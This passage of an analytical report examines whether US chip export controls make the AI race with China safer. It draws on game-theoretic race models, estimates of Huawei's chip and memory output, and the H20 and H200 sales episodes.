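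Military defences can also look like preparations for an attack. Aschenbrenner predicts "impenetrable missile defense", but also sensors that can locate submarines and drones that can disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the mere impression that a rival could prevent retaliation might undermine deterrence. The same technology could therefore protect Americans from a rogue state but also make China more likely to use its nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

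### A say in the rules

Aschenbrenner expects the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the Americans will win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs. He cites the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for giving up weapons. Anthropic makes a less dramatic argument. It argues that the political systems that build the best AI will shape the norms for everyone, and that safety talks with China will go best while the United States is far ahead.

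Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty between equals. He argues that if a few months' lead could be decisive, either side could break the agreement in secret and win before the other reacted. He says the Cold War treaties of the 1980s were stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained them little. Amodei, who is somewhat more hopeful, told ChinaTalk that agreements might make things 10 percent safer and that the world should take that 10 percent, but that superpowers would stop only if they saw much stronger evidence of danger.

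Of the four reasons, this one depends on the largest lead, because the rival must give up hope of winning. The leader must also want rules that bind itself, and the rival must prefer a deal to a last attempt at sabotage. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that a losing country might try a military attack. The American promise of non-interference is probably the weakest part of the plan, because Beijing would have less reason to rely on it the more complete the American victory was. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is especially plausible when a country on the verge of AGI cannot credibly commit not to dominate others.

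The nuclear precedent is also less helpful than it seems, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty is better evidence that two rivals can agree to restrain third countries than that one leader can set terms for its main rival. The treaty dates from 1968, nearly two decades after the first Soviet nuclear test, and both the United States and the Soviet Union supported it.

### Against racing to AGI

*Against racing to AGI* is useful because it accepts much of what Aschenbrenner believes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the case for racing rests on four assumptions: AGI is possible soon, it gives a decisive advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and another country is racing or soon will be. They first grant all four and argue that racing would still be a mistake, even for a purely self-interested country. Later they question whether AGI would give a decisive advantage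 and whether another country is racing or soon will be.

The argument uses a simple game between two countries, each of which can race or hold back. The table shows one country's payoff at each stage.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
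| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, racing gives a country a higher payoff whatever its rival does (4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races). This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would be better off holding back. The payoff when both race then falls from 2 to 1 to reflect risks including misaligned AI, war, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. In the last row, a country does best by holding back if its rival does the same, but should still race if its rival races.

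Most of the argument depends on that last step. In the third row, a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back, so its only positive reason for restraint is the higher value of cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not estimate how likely such cooperation is, but they point out that Cold War rivals managed it and that inspectors could monitor the large data centres that frontier AI needs.

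A country's best choice then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, the last row gives an expected payoff of 5*p* for holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. Holding back is better when

5*p* > 1 + 2*p*, or *p* > 1/3.

The threshold is only an illustration, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on anything but the order of the payoffs.

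They define racing as AI policy driven mainly by the wish to speed up one's own development and arrive first. A country that limited its rival's chips and then spent the extra time on testing would not be racing in this sense, and Amodei could say this is his proposal. But Beijing can see the chip restrictions immediately and cannot verify that Americans intend to be careful. The controls could therefore convince Chinese leaders that they are in a race, whatever Washington plans to do with its lead.

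### Is China racing for the same goal?

Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and government services, rather than to build AGI. This is the purpose of the national "AI Plus" programme. Planned spending is consistent with this. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in 2025 that no real race was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing the weights of many of their best models.

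There is also evidence that China is seeking more advanced AI. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and that China's military and security agencies have long wanted better AI. Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. Aschenbrenner predicted that Beijing would mobilise later, once its leaders understood what AGI could do, much as Google made a serious effort only after ChatGPT appeared.

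Chan attributes China's focus on cheap and practical AI partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so its current behavior is an uncertain guide to what it wants. A country without enough compute to build AGI has good reason to concentrate on other uses. Some of China's apparent restraint could be an effect of the controls and might disappear if the United States lifted them. But Chan also says the controls pushed Beijing into a national effort to make its own chips, which could later support a race for AGI.

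If Chan is right about Beijing's goals, there is much less reason to fear a Chinese decisive advantage, and American developers could pause safely with a smaller lead. The case for building defences first would weaken less, since a Chinese company with purely commercial aims could still publish a model that helps attackers.

Acting on the fear of an AI race could also start one. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's account helps create the dangerous world it describes by treating AI as a matter of national survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Aschenbrenner, however, thinks it would be reckless to count on Chinese restraint and wants the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

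### Who gains from the argument

Many people in this debate have money at stake. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of spreading fear to limit competition. Others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Anthropic also needs enormous numbers of chips, so it could benefit if fewer went to China. According to Lawfare, Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his forecasts when he published them. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University.

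Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that they hurt the United States as well as his company because Chinese developers will turn to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, according to Brussels Report. Other opponents say that chip sales spread American influence by making foreign developers depend on American technology. Feith answers that winning a large share of the Chinese chip market could weaken the United States elsewhere, since Chinese companies would use the chips to train better models and sell AI services around the world. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei also questioned whether the sales spread American influence and compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Analytics India Magazine (2026).

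With so much money involved, statements that go against the speaker's own case deserve some extra weight. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, as Nvidia warns. He supports the controls anyway because he expects the dangerous period to come by 2030 at the latest. His argument for the controls is much weaker if powerful AI takes much longer to arrive.

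## How much safety does a lead buy in models of a technology race?

The safety argument for chip controls assumes that a developer with a bigger lead will take more precautions. Several researchers have examined that assumption with mathematical models of what each competitor in a race would do if it acted purely in its own interest. These models can show what the safety benefit of a lead depends on and when a larger lead adds nothing. They do not measure how dangerous AI is, because the researchers choose the numbers that go into them.

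### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model is from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

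Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

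- It can let the leader win, which gives it an expected payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then works safely with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.

Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It has no reason to choose less, because a winner's expected payoff is simply its own safety level. Safety cannot exceed 1, so

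leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. The table applies it to four cases.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |

Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety. But if enmity also doubles, safety falls back to 0.4, so a chip control that raises enmity by the same proportion as the lead does not improve safety. In the last row, the lead exceeds enmity, so the leader is already completely safe and a larger lead would not help.

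Enmity in this sense is high when the winner of the race would gain great power over the loser, even if the two countries have no other quarrel. If Chinese leaders share Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence would give the winner, their enmity is close to 1, and a given lead adds the least safety.

The formula expresses the lead as a fraction of the delay that complete precautions would cause. If that delay were 12 months, the current American lead of about seven months would be 7/12, or 0.58, which is enough for complete safety at an enmity of 0.5. If the delay were three years, the same lead would be only 0.19, and the leader would choose a safety level of 0.39. Nobody knows how long adequate precautions for very advanced AI would take, so nobody can tell from the model whether a seven-month lead is large or small.

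### More teams, more information and more luck

In the model, when more than two teams compete and all capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends on its gap to the second-ranked team. This limits what chip controls can achieve, because the closest competitor of a leading American company is probably another American company, and holding back China would not widen the gap between them. Controls could still help if American companies mind losing to each other much less than losing to China, but in the model every team has the same enmity towards every other.

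The table shows how the number of teams and their knowledge affect the risk. Its figures come from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, with the largest possible difference in capability set equal to the progress a team gives up for complete safety.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
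| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. One exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The race is safest when no team knows even its own capability, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or just make its own victory more dangerous. Once teams know their own capability, learning about their rivals' can make the race safer or more dangerous. Both leader and follower are tempted to cut corners if the gap is small, but less so if it is large, because the leader feels secure and the follower sees little chance of winning.

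*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model by letting luck affect who wins. The "decisiveness" of the race is how reliably better performance wins. In the paper's formula, a country with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 73 percent at 5 and 88 percent at 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is again the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*.

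Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety becomes a more reliable way to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one and low when nobody knows which approach will work. Frontier AI is probably closer to the first case now, since performance improves fairly predictably with compute. A breakthrough in algorithms could make the outcome of the race much less predictable.

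In one of the paper's examples, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher. One of the paper's historical cases is the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Uncertainty about how many smuggled chips China has could lead to a similar mistake.

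### Laggards that gamble

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a wider gap between two teams that know each other's capabilities never makes the leader less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gets a different result by letting each country decide when to deploy a technology. A country can wait while its knowledge improves, deploy a modest version it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A country that waits long enough can deploy safely, but its rival may win first.

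A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why a gap can be dangerous. Suppose the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 15 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses anyway. With payoffs of 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster, deploying is better when

−0.10 − 0.75*e* > −*e*, or *e* > 0.4.

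If chip controls reduced the laggard's chance of winning to 5 percent and left the other risk unchanged, the laggard would gamble only if its enmity were above about 0.67. Controls could therefore prevent a gamble by making it unlikely to succeed. But controls that left the laggard with a reasonable chance of winning and raised its enmity from 0.3 to 0.5 would cause it to gamble.

In the full model, a race is often safest when the laggard is too far behind to have much chance even if it cuts corners. But when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, a tie can be safer than a gap, because a country that has caught up can compete using a version of the technology that it understands better. China's strong AI models make it look more like a capable laggard than one with little chance.

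Stafford and colleagues conclude that outsiders might make such a race safer by helping either the laggard catch up or the leader get further ahead. They caution against treating this as general advice, because reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the lowest achievable risk of disaster.

They also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, neither country needs to deploy the most powerful version of its technology if deployment carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent. If research cuts that risk to just under 17 percent, both countries always deploy it, and the total risk rises. Using a lead for safety research therefore helps only if the research makes deployment safe enough to offset the countries' greater willingness to deploy.

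### The risk from a second arrival

*Racing to the Precipice* counts only the risk from the winner's AI. If the follower later finishes its own system, that system could also cause a disaster. Suppose the leader's system carries a 10 percent chance of disaster and the follower's carries an independent 20 percent chance. The probability of avoiding both disasters is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the total risk is 28 percent, compared with 10 percent if the leader stops the follower from finishing its system.

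Extra testing by the leader has a limited effect on this total. If it halves the risk from the leader's system to 5 percent, the total falls only to 24 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.8). If the leader shares safety methods that halve the follower's risk to 10 percent, the total falls to 19 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The assumption that the two risks are independent matters somewhat, because systems built in similar ways may share flaws. If the follower's system failed whenever the leader's did, the total would be 20 percent.

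A lead that only delays the follower therefore leaves much of the risk in place, unless the follower's system becomes safer in the meantime. To remove the remaining risk, the leader would also need an agreement, a defence against the follower's system, or enough power to stop the follower from building it.

The prospect of a second arrival can also make countries less careful. In a variant of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's precautions also affect the overall risk. Both countries then spend less on safety because each gets less of the benefit from its own precautions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the leader sometimes deploys a riskier version to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

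### A model of compute restrictions

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models restrictions on a rival's hardware more directly. The model covers the period in which AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader gets through this period in 18 months and faces a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from its own systems. Both numbers come from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan describes the model's inputs as illustrative.

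The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it learns from the leader. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because less remains to learn. If the follower's own research speed stays constant, the time it needs to catch a leader that stops is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ,

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A leader can therefore stop for longer than its lead would suggest. In Gan's main scenario, which also lets the follower's research accelerate, a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause.

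Gan then compares policies that lengthen the catch-up time. Slowing the follower's research represents hardware restrictions, and slowing diffusion represents better protection of algorithms.

| Policy | Catch-up time | Risk if the leader pauses for 12 months | Risk if the leader pauses for as long as it can stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new restriction | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
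| Follower's own research slowed by 25% | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

If neither country pauses, the total risk is 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader cuts it to 29 percent without any new restrictions. Adding hardware restrictions lowers it by only about one more percentage point, unless the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer. These figures may understate the value of chip controls, because the scenario starts with a six-month lead that existing controls may have helped to create.

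How the leader slows down also matters. If it caps its monthly risk, its own chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75 to 65 percent, but the total risk from both countries rises from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader most towards the end, when systems are most dangerous, so the follower catches up and both countries operate highly dangerous systems at the same time.

These totals assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other. If both countries pause for 24 months, the remaining risk is 7 percent with that assumption and 79 percent without it. In Gan's model, this problem of the second arrival affects the risk far more than any of the restrictions do.

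Compute also affects how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause. Each needs time to detect and respond to secret development by the other. In Gan's example, an agreement can work only while a cheating follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, and the agreement stops working after 18.9 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in only 4.4 months, so the agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

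Chip controls could therefore help an agreement by giving the leader more time to respond to cheating. But an agreement is harder to keep when one side expects to do better in a race. If the leader expected to gain 60 percent of the control at stake in an open race, instead of half, the agreement would last only 2.9 months, because the follower would gain less from cooperating. In a related model, *The IAEA Solution*, the follower gives up one kind of technology in return for other discoveries from the leader. The size of the gap between them determines whether this exchange can prevent a race.

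Racing within one country is a separate problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same model to three competing companies. They finish in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. At that slower pace, a foreign follower would overtake them after about 13.6 months.

### Where the assumptions fit AI poorly

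In the simplest models, a developer chooses an exact level of safety and gives up speed to reach it. In practice, a developer cannot measure how safe a new kind of system is, so it may spend months on testing and still miss a serious problem. Safety work also does not always slow development. A developer can give safety researchers compute that would otherwise serve customers, and Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute.

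In most of the models, both competitors also agree about the danger. A government that thinks a disaster is very unlikely will see little reason to slow down, even with a large lead. If a government thinks losing is worse than a disaster, its enmity would be above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues set aside.

The models are also weak in how they treat capability. *Racing to the Precipice* and the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues fix each side's capability in advance, although China can respond to chip controls by investing in its own factories, and its developers learn from American AI models. Gan's model includes that learning but not Chinese investment in response to the controls.

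The models also assume that both sides want to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether the United States and China are already racing. If they are not, the models overstate the lead the United States needs.

These models mostly concern disasters caused by developing or deploying the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the risk of preventive war but leave it out of their model. The formula Δ/*e* also omits this risk, so under it a larger lead can never do harm.

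## Can China make its own AI chips, and do the controls speed that up?

China could respond to the controls by making more chips at home, an obvious response that the race models mostly leave out. It can already make AI chips. Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company, designs the country's leading ones, the Ascend series. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes most of Huawei's processors, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest memory manufacturer. How much compute China can supply depends on how densely SMIC prints transistors, how many of the processors work, and how much fast memory Huawei can get.

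### Lithography, yields and memory

Transistors are the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations, and a manufacturer that fits more of them into the same area can make a faster chip. TSMC does this with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China cannot buy. China's SMIC uses an older type of lithography and prints the finest layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects this two-to-one gap to last until at least 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

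A company can partly make up for low density with a larger die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. But a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random at a rate of *D* per square millimetre, the share of dies of area *A* that have none is

yield = e^(−*DA*).

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's phone processors work. Each has an area of 137 square millimetres. A die of 800 square millimetres, which is near the maximum size, is 5.84 times as large, so at the same defect rate its yield would be

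0.70^5.84 ≈ 0.12, or 12 percent.

The actual yields are uncertain. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields below 50 percent for SMIC and about 90 percent for TSMC on processes of the same generation.

Huawei has responded by shrinking its dies. Its main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of these dies reportedly came from TSMC through the Sophgo front. The Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so SMIC would get roughly three times as many working dies per wafer. But each chip has less silicon for calculation.

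High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the tightest limit on China's AI chip production. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it in the last months of 2024, before the American restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. CXMT had reportedly started trial production of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, and Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier.

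Prices also point to a shortage of memory. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* reported in September 2026 that Chinese companies had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent in two months as memory became more expensive.

### How much Huawei can produce

Epoch AI published a detailed estimate of Huawei's output in September 2026. Because memory limits production, Epoch estimated how many chips each source of memory could supply and converted those chips into H100-equivalents.

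The stockpile shows how this works. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, which held 16 gigabytes each, or about 166.4 million gigabytes in all. Chips made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 121.6 million of that. A 910C needs 128 gigabytes, but one in five fails in assembly, so each working chip uses up 160. The rest of the stockpile is therefore enough for

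(166.4 million − 121.6 million) ÷ 160 = 280,000 chips.

Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. The table gives Epoch's estimates for all of Huawei's 2026 production. The last column is calculated from the chips' peak speeds.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
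| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's total at 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in the same year, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is about seven times as powerful on paper. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6 percent if the uncertain inputs are all set in Huawei's favour.

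Some of those inputs are weak. Epoch AI estimates smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung memory, and calls the result highly speculative. Its figure for Chinese HBM also looks optimistic given Downing's report that nobody in China was producing it in volume. But if CXMT and its smaller competitor XMC supplied no HBM, Huawei's total would fall by only about 14 percent.

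The estimate covers only Huawei. Epoch AI assumes Huawei provides about 80 percent of the compute that Chinese chip designers produce, so the national total would be around 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The other designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, compete with Huawei for the same memory.

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend much more on Chinese HBM. If it had no other memory, Epoch AI estimates, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The reason for the gap would change over that time:

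| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

The first column improves for Huawei because CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch AI uses an industry forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The second column gets worse because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, so more memory will help Huawei less than it would today.

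Published comparisons of individual chips vary widely, partly because they use different number formats. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that Nvidia's B200 was three times as fast as the Ascend 910C on 16-bit numbers, and they thought Chinese hardware was catching up. Epoch AI later compared two newer chips on 4-bit numbers, which developers commonly use to run models, and found a gap of 6.75 times. It expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei compares better on memory speed. By that measure, it would produce 3.2 percent as much as Nvidia in 2028, using only Chinese HBM.

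### Could Huawei catch up another way?

Huawei can compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 Ascend chips, while a standard Nvidia system links 72. Any two chips in Nvidia's system can exchange data at full speed, but distant chips in Huawei's must share connections that can become congested. Huawei's system could work well for models that keep most communication between nearby chips, but the company hasn't published measurements showing how well it runs them.

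Huawei's software is also far behind. Developers program Nvidia chips with CUDA, which has been in use since 2007, and Ascend chips with a newer and less reliable system called CANN. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei's own engineers couldn't get a training run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. H100-equivalents therefore probably overstate what Ascend chips can do in practice.

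For the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processor dies so that two layers of older transistors take up the area of one. The first Ascend chip with this design is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack much denser dies in 2028. Stacking makes the yield problem worse, because both dies have to work. If 12 percent of large dies work and nobody tests them before stacking, fewer than 2 percent of the pairs will work.

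More smuggling would help Huawei, but its output would remain far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, its output would rise to about 11 percent of Nvidia's, at a cost of more than $40 billion. In a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

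These forecasts depend on the current restrictions staying in place. If SMIC obtained better lithography machines, or if CXMT could buy all the equipment it wanted, the gap could narrow much sooner.

### Do the controls give Huawei a protected market?

Opponents of the controls say the restrictions help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit Chinese ones, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, made a similar case for selling China chips that were not the newest.

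According to the argument that the controls help Chinese chipmakers, Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, which can then spend more on research. Their engineers also adapt software to Huawei's Ascend chips and report faults, which makes the chips easier for the next customer to use. If Nvidia could sell to these developers, the argument goes, many would stay with its CUDA software, and the United States would keep its ability to cut them off later.

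Chinese buyers have moved towards domestic chips. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, and Huang said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50 percent. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese suppliers to take nearly all of the market. But market share is a poor measure of progress, because if a country bans imports, domestic companies will have 100 percent of the market even if they make no more chips than before.

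The controls probably do speed up the development of Chinese AI chip software. Epoch AI thinks they have made progress much harder and slower for Huawei overall, but accepts that they push more work onto the company's Ascend chips. Chinese developers short of compute have a strong incentive to make those chips run well, and many of them publish their methods. If this continues, CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips, could improve faster than it would without the controls.

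Supporters of the controls reply, first, that Beijing wanted its own chips long before 2022. A 2017 national AI plan listed hardware among China's weaknesses, and the state has since invested heavily in the industry. Blablová and Rahman note that SMIC receives substantial state support and that officials urge companies to buy Chinese chips.

The second reply is that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. Extra orders for its Ascend chips don't increase the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so in the short term they mostly raise prices. By the same reasoning, an Nvidia chip sold to China now wouldn't displace a Huawei chip, because Huawei would sell its chip to someone else and China would have both.

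Demand matters more over several years, because high prices and full order books pay for new factories. The controls could therefore give China a stronger chip industry in the 2030s than it would otherwise have had, even though they leave it with much less compute in the 2020s. How serious this is depends on when the most dangerous AI arrives. Amodei accepts this tradeoff because he expects such AI to arrive by 2030.

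Only the ban on finished chips removes a competitor from Huawei's market. The controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory directly limit what Huawei and its suppliers can make. The United States could in principle keep those controls and drop the chip ban, which is close to what the H200 policy attempted.

Equipment controls can also steer Chinese investment towards equipment they don't cover. They mostly exclude the machines that bond stacked dies together, which Huawei needs for its planned stacked processors. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Some of those machines may go to memory makers, so the increase is only a rough sign of Huawei's plans.

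### What happened when the United States allowed sales

The H20 and H200 were two tests of whether selling American chips to China would keep it dependent on them. Chinese buyers had large H20 orders pending when Washington halted sales of the chip in 2025. After Washington allowed sales again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that the chip had security flaws, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying it, and the expected sales did not return.

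The H200 was a much better product, and expectations were higher. In one forecast for 2026, legally imported H200s supplied about 60 percent of China's new compute and Huawei's chips about 25 percent. The nearly 880,000 chips the United States had approved by May would have added at least as much compute as Huawei's production for the year.

Hardly any H200s reached China in the first half of the year. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the small number he described included chips sent to Hong Kong.

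Beijing loosened its limits slightly over the summer, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence allowed it up to about 100,000. Most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) adds that these had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

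Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no plans to resume, but gave no reason.

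The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of these sales for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be only $4,000 for each of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Even at $10,000 each, far below the H100's launch price, they would have cost $6 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the true number is much lower.

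Demand for H200s in China was strong despite Beijing's limits. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. CNA also cites a report that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to use Chinese chips to run their models. Beijing itself was thus protecting Huawei's market by limiting purchases of chips that Washington had agreed to sell.

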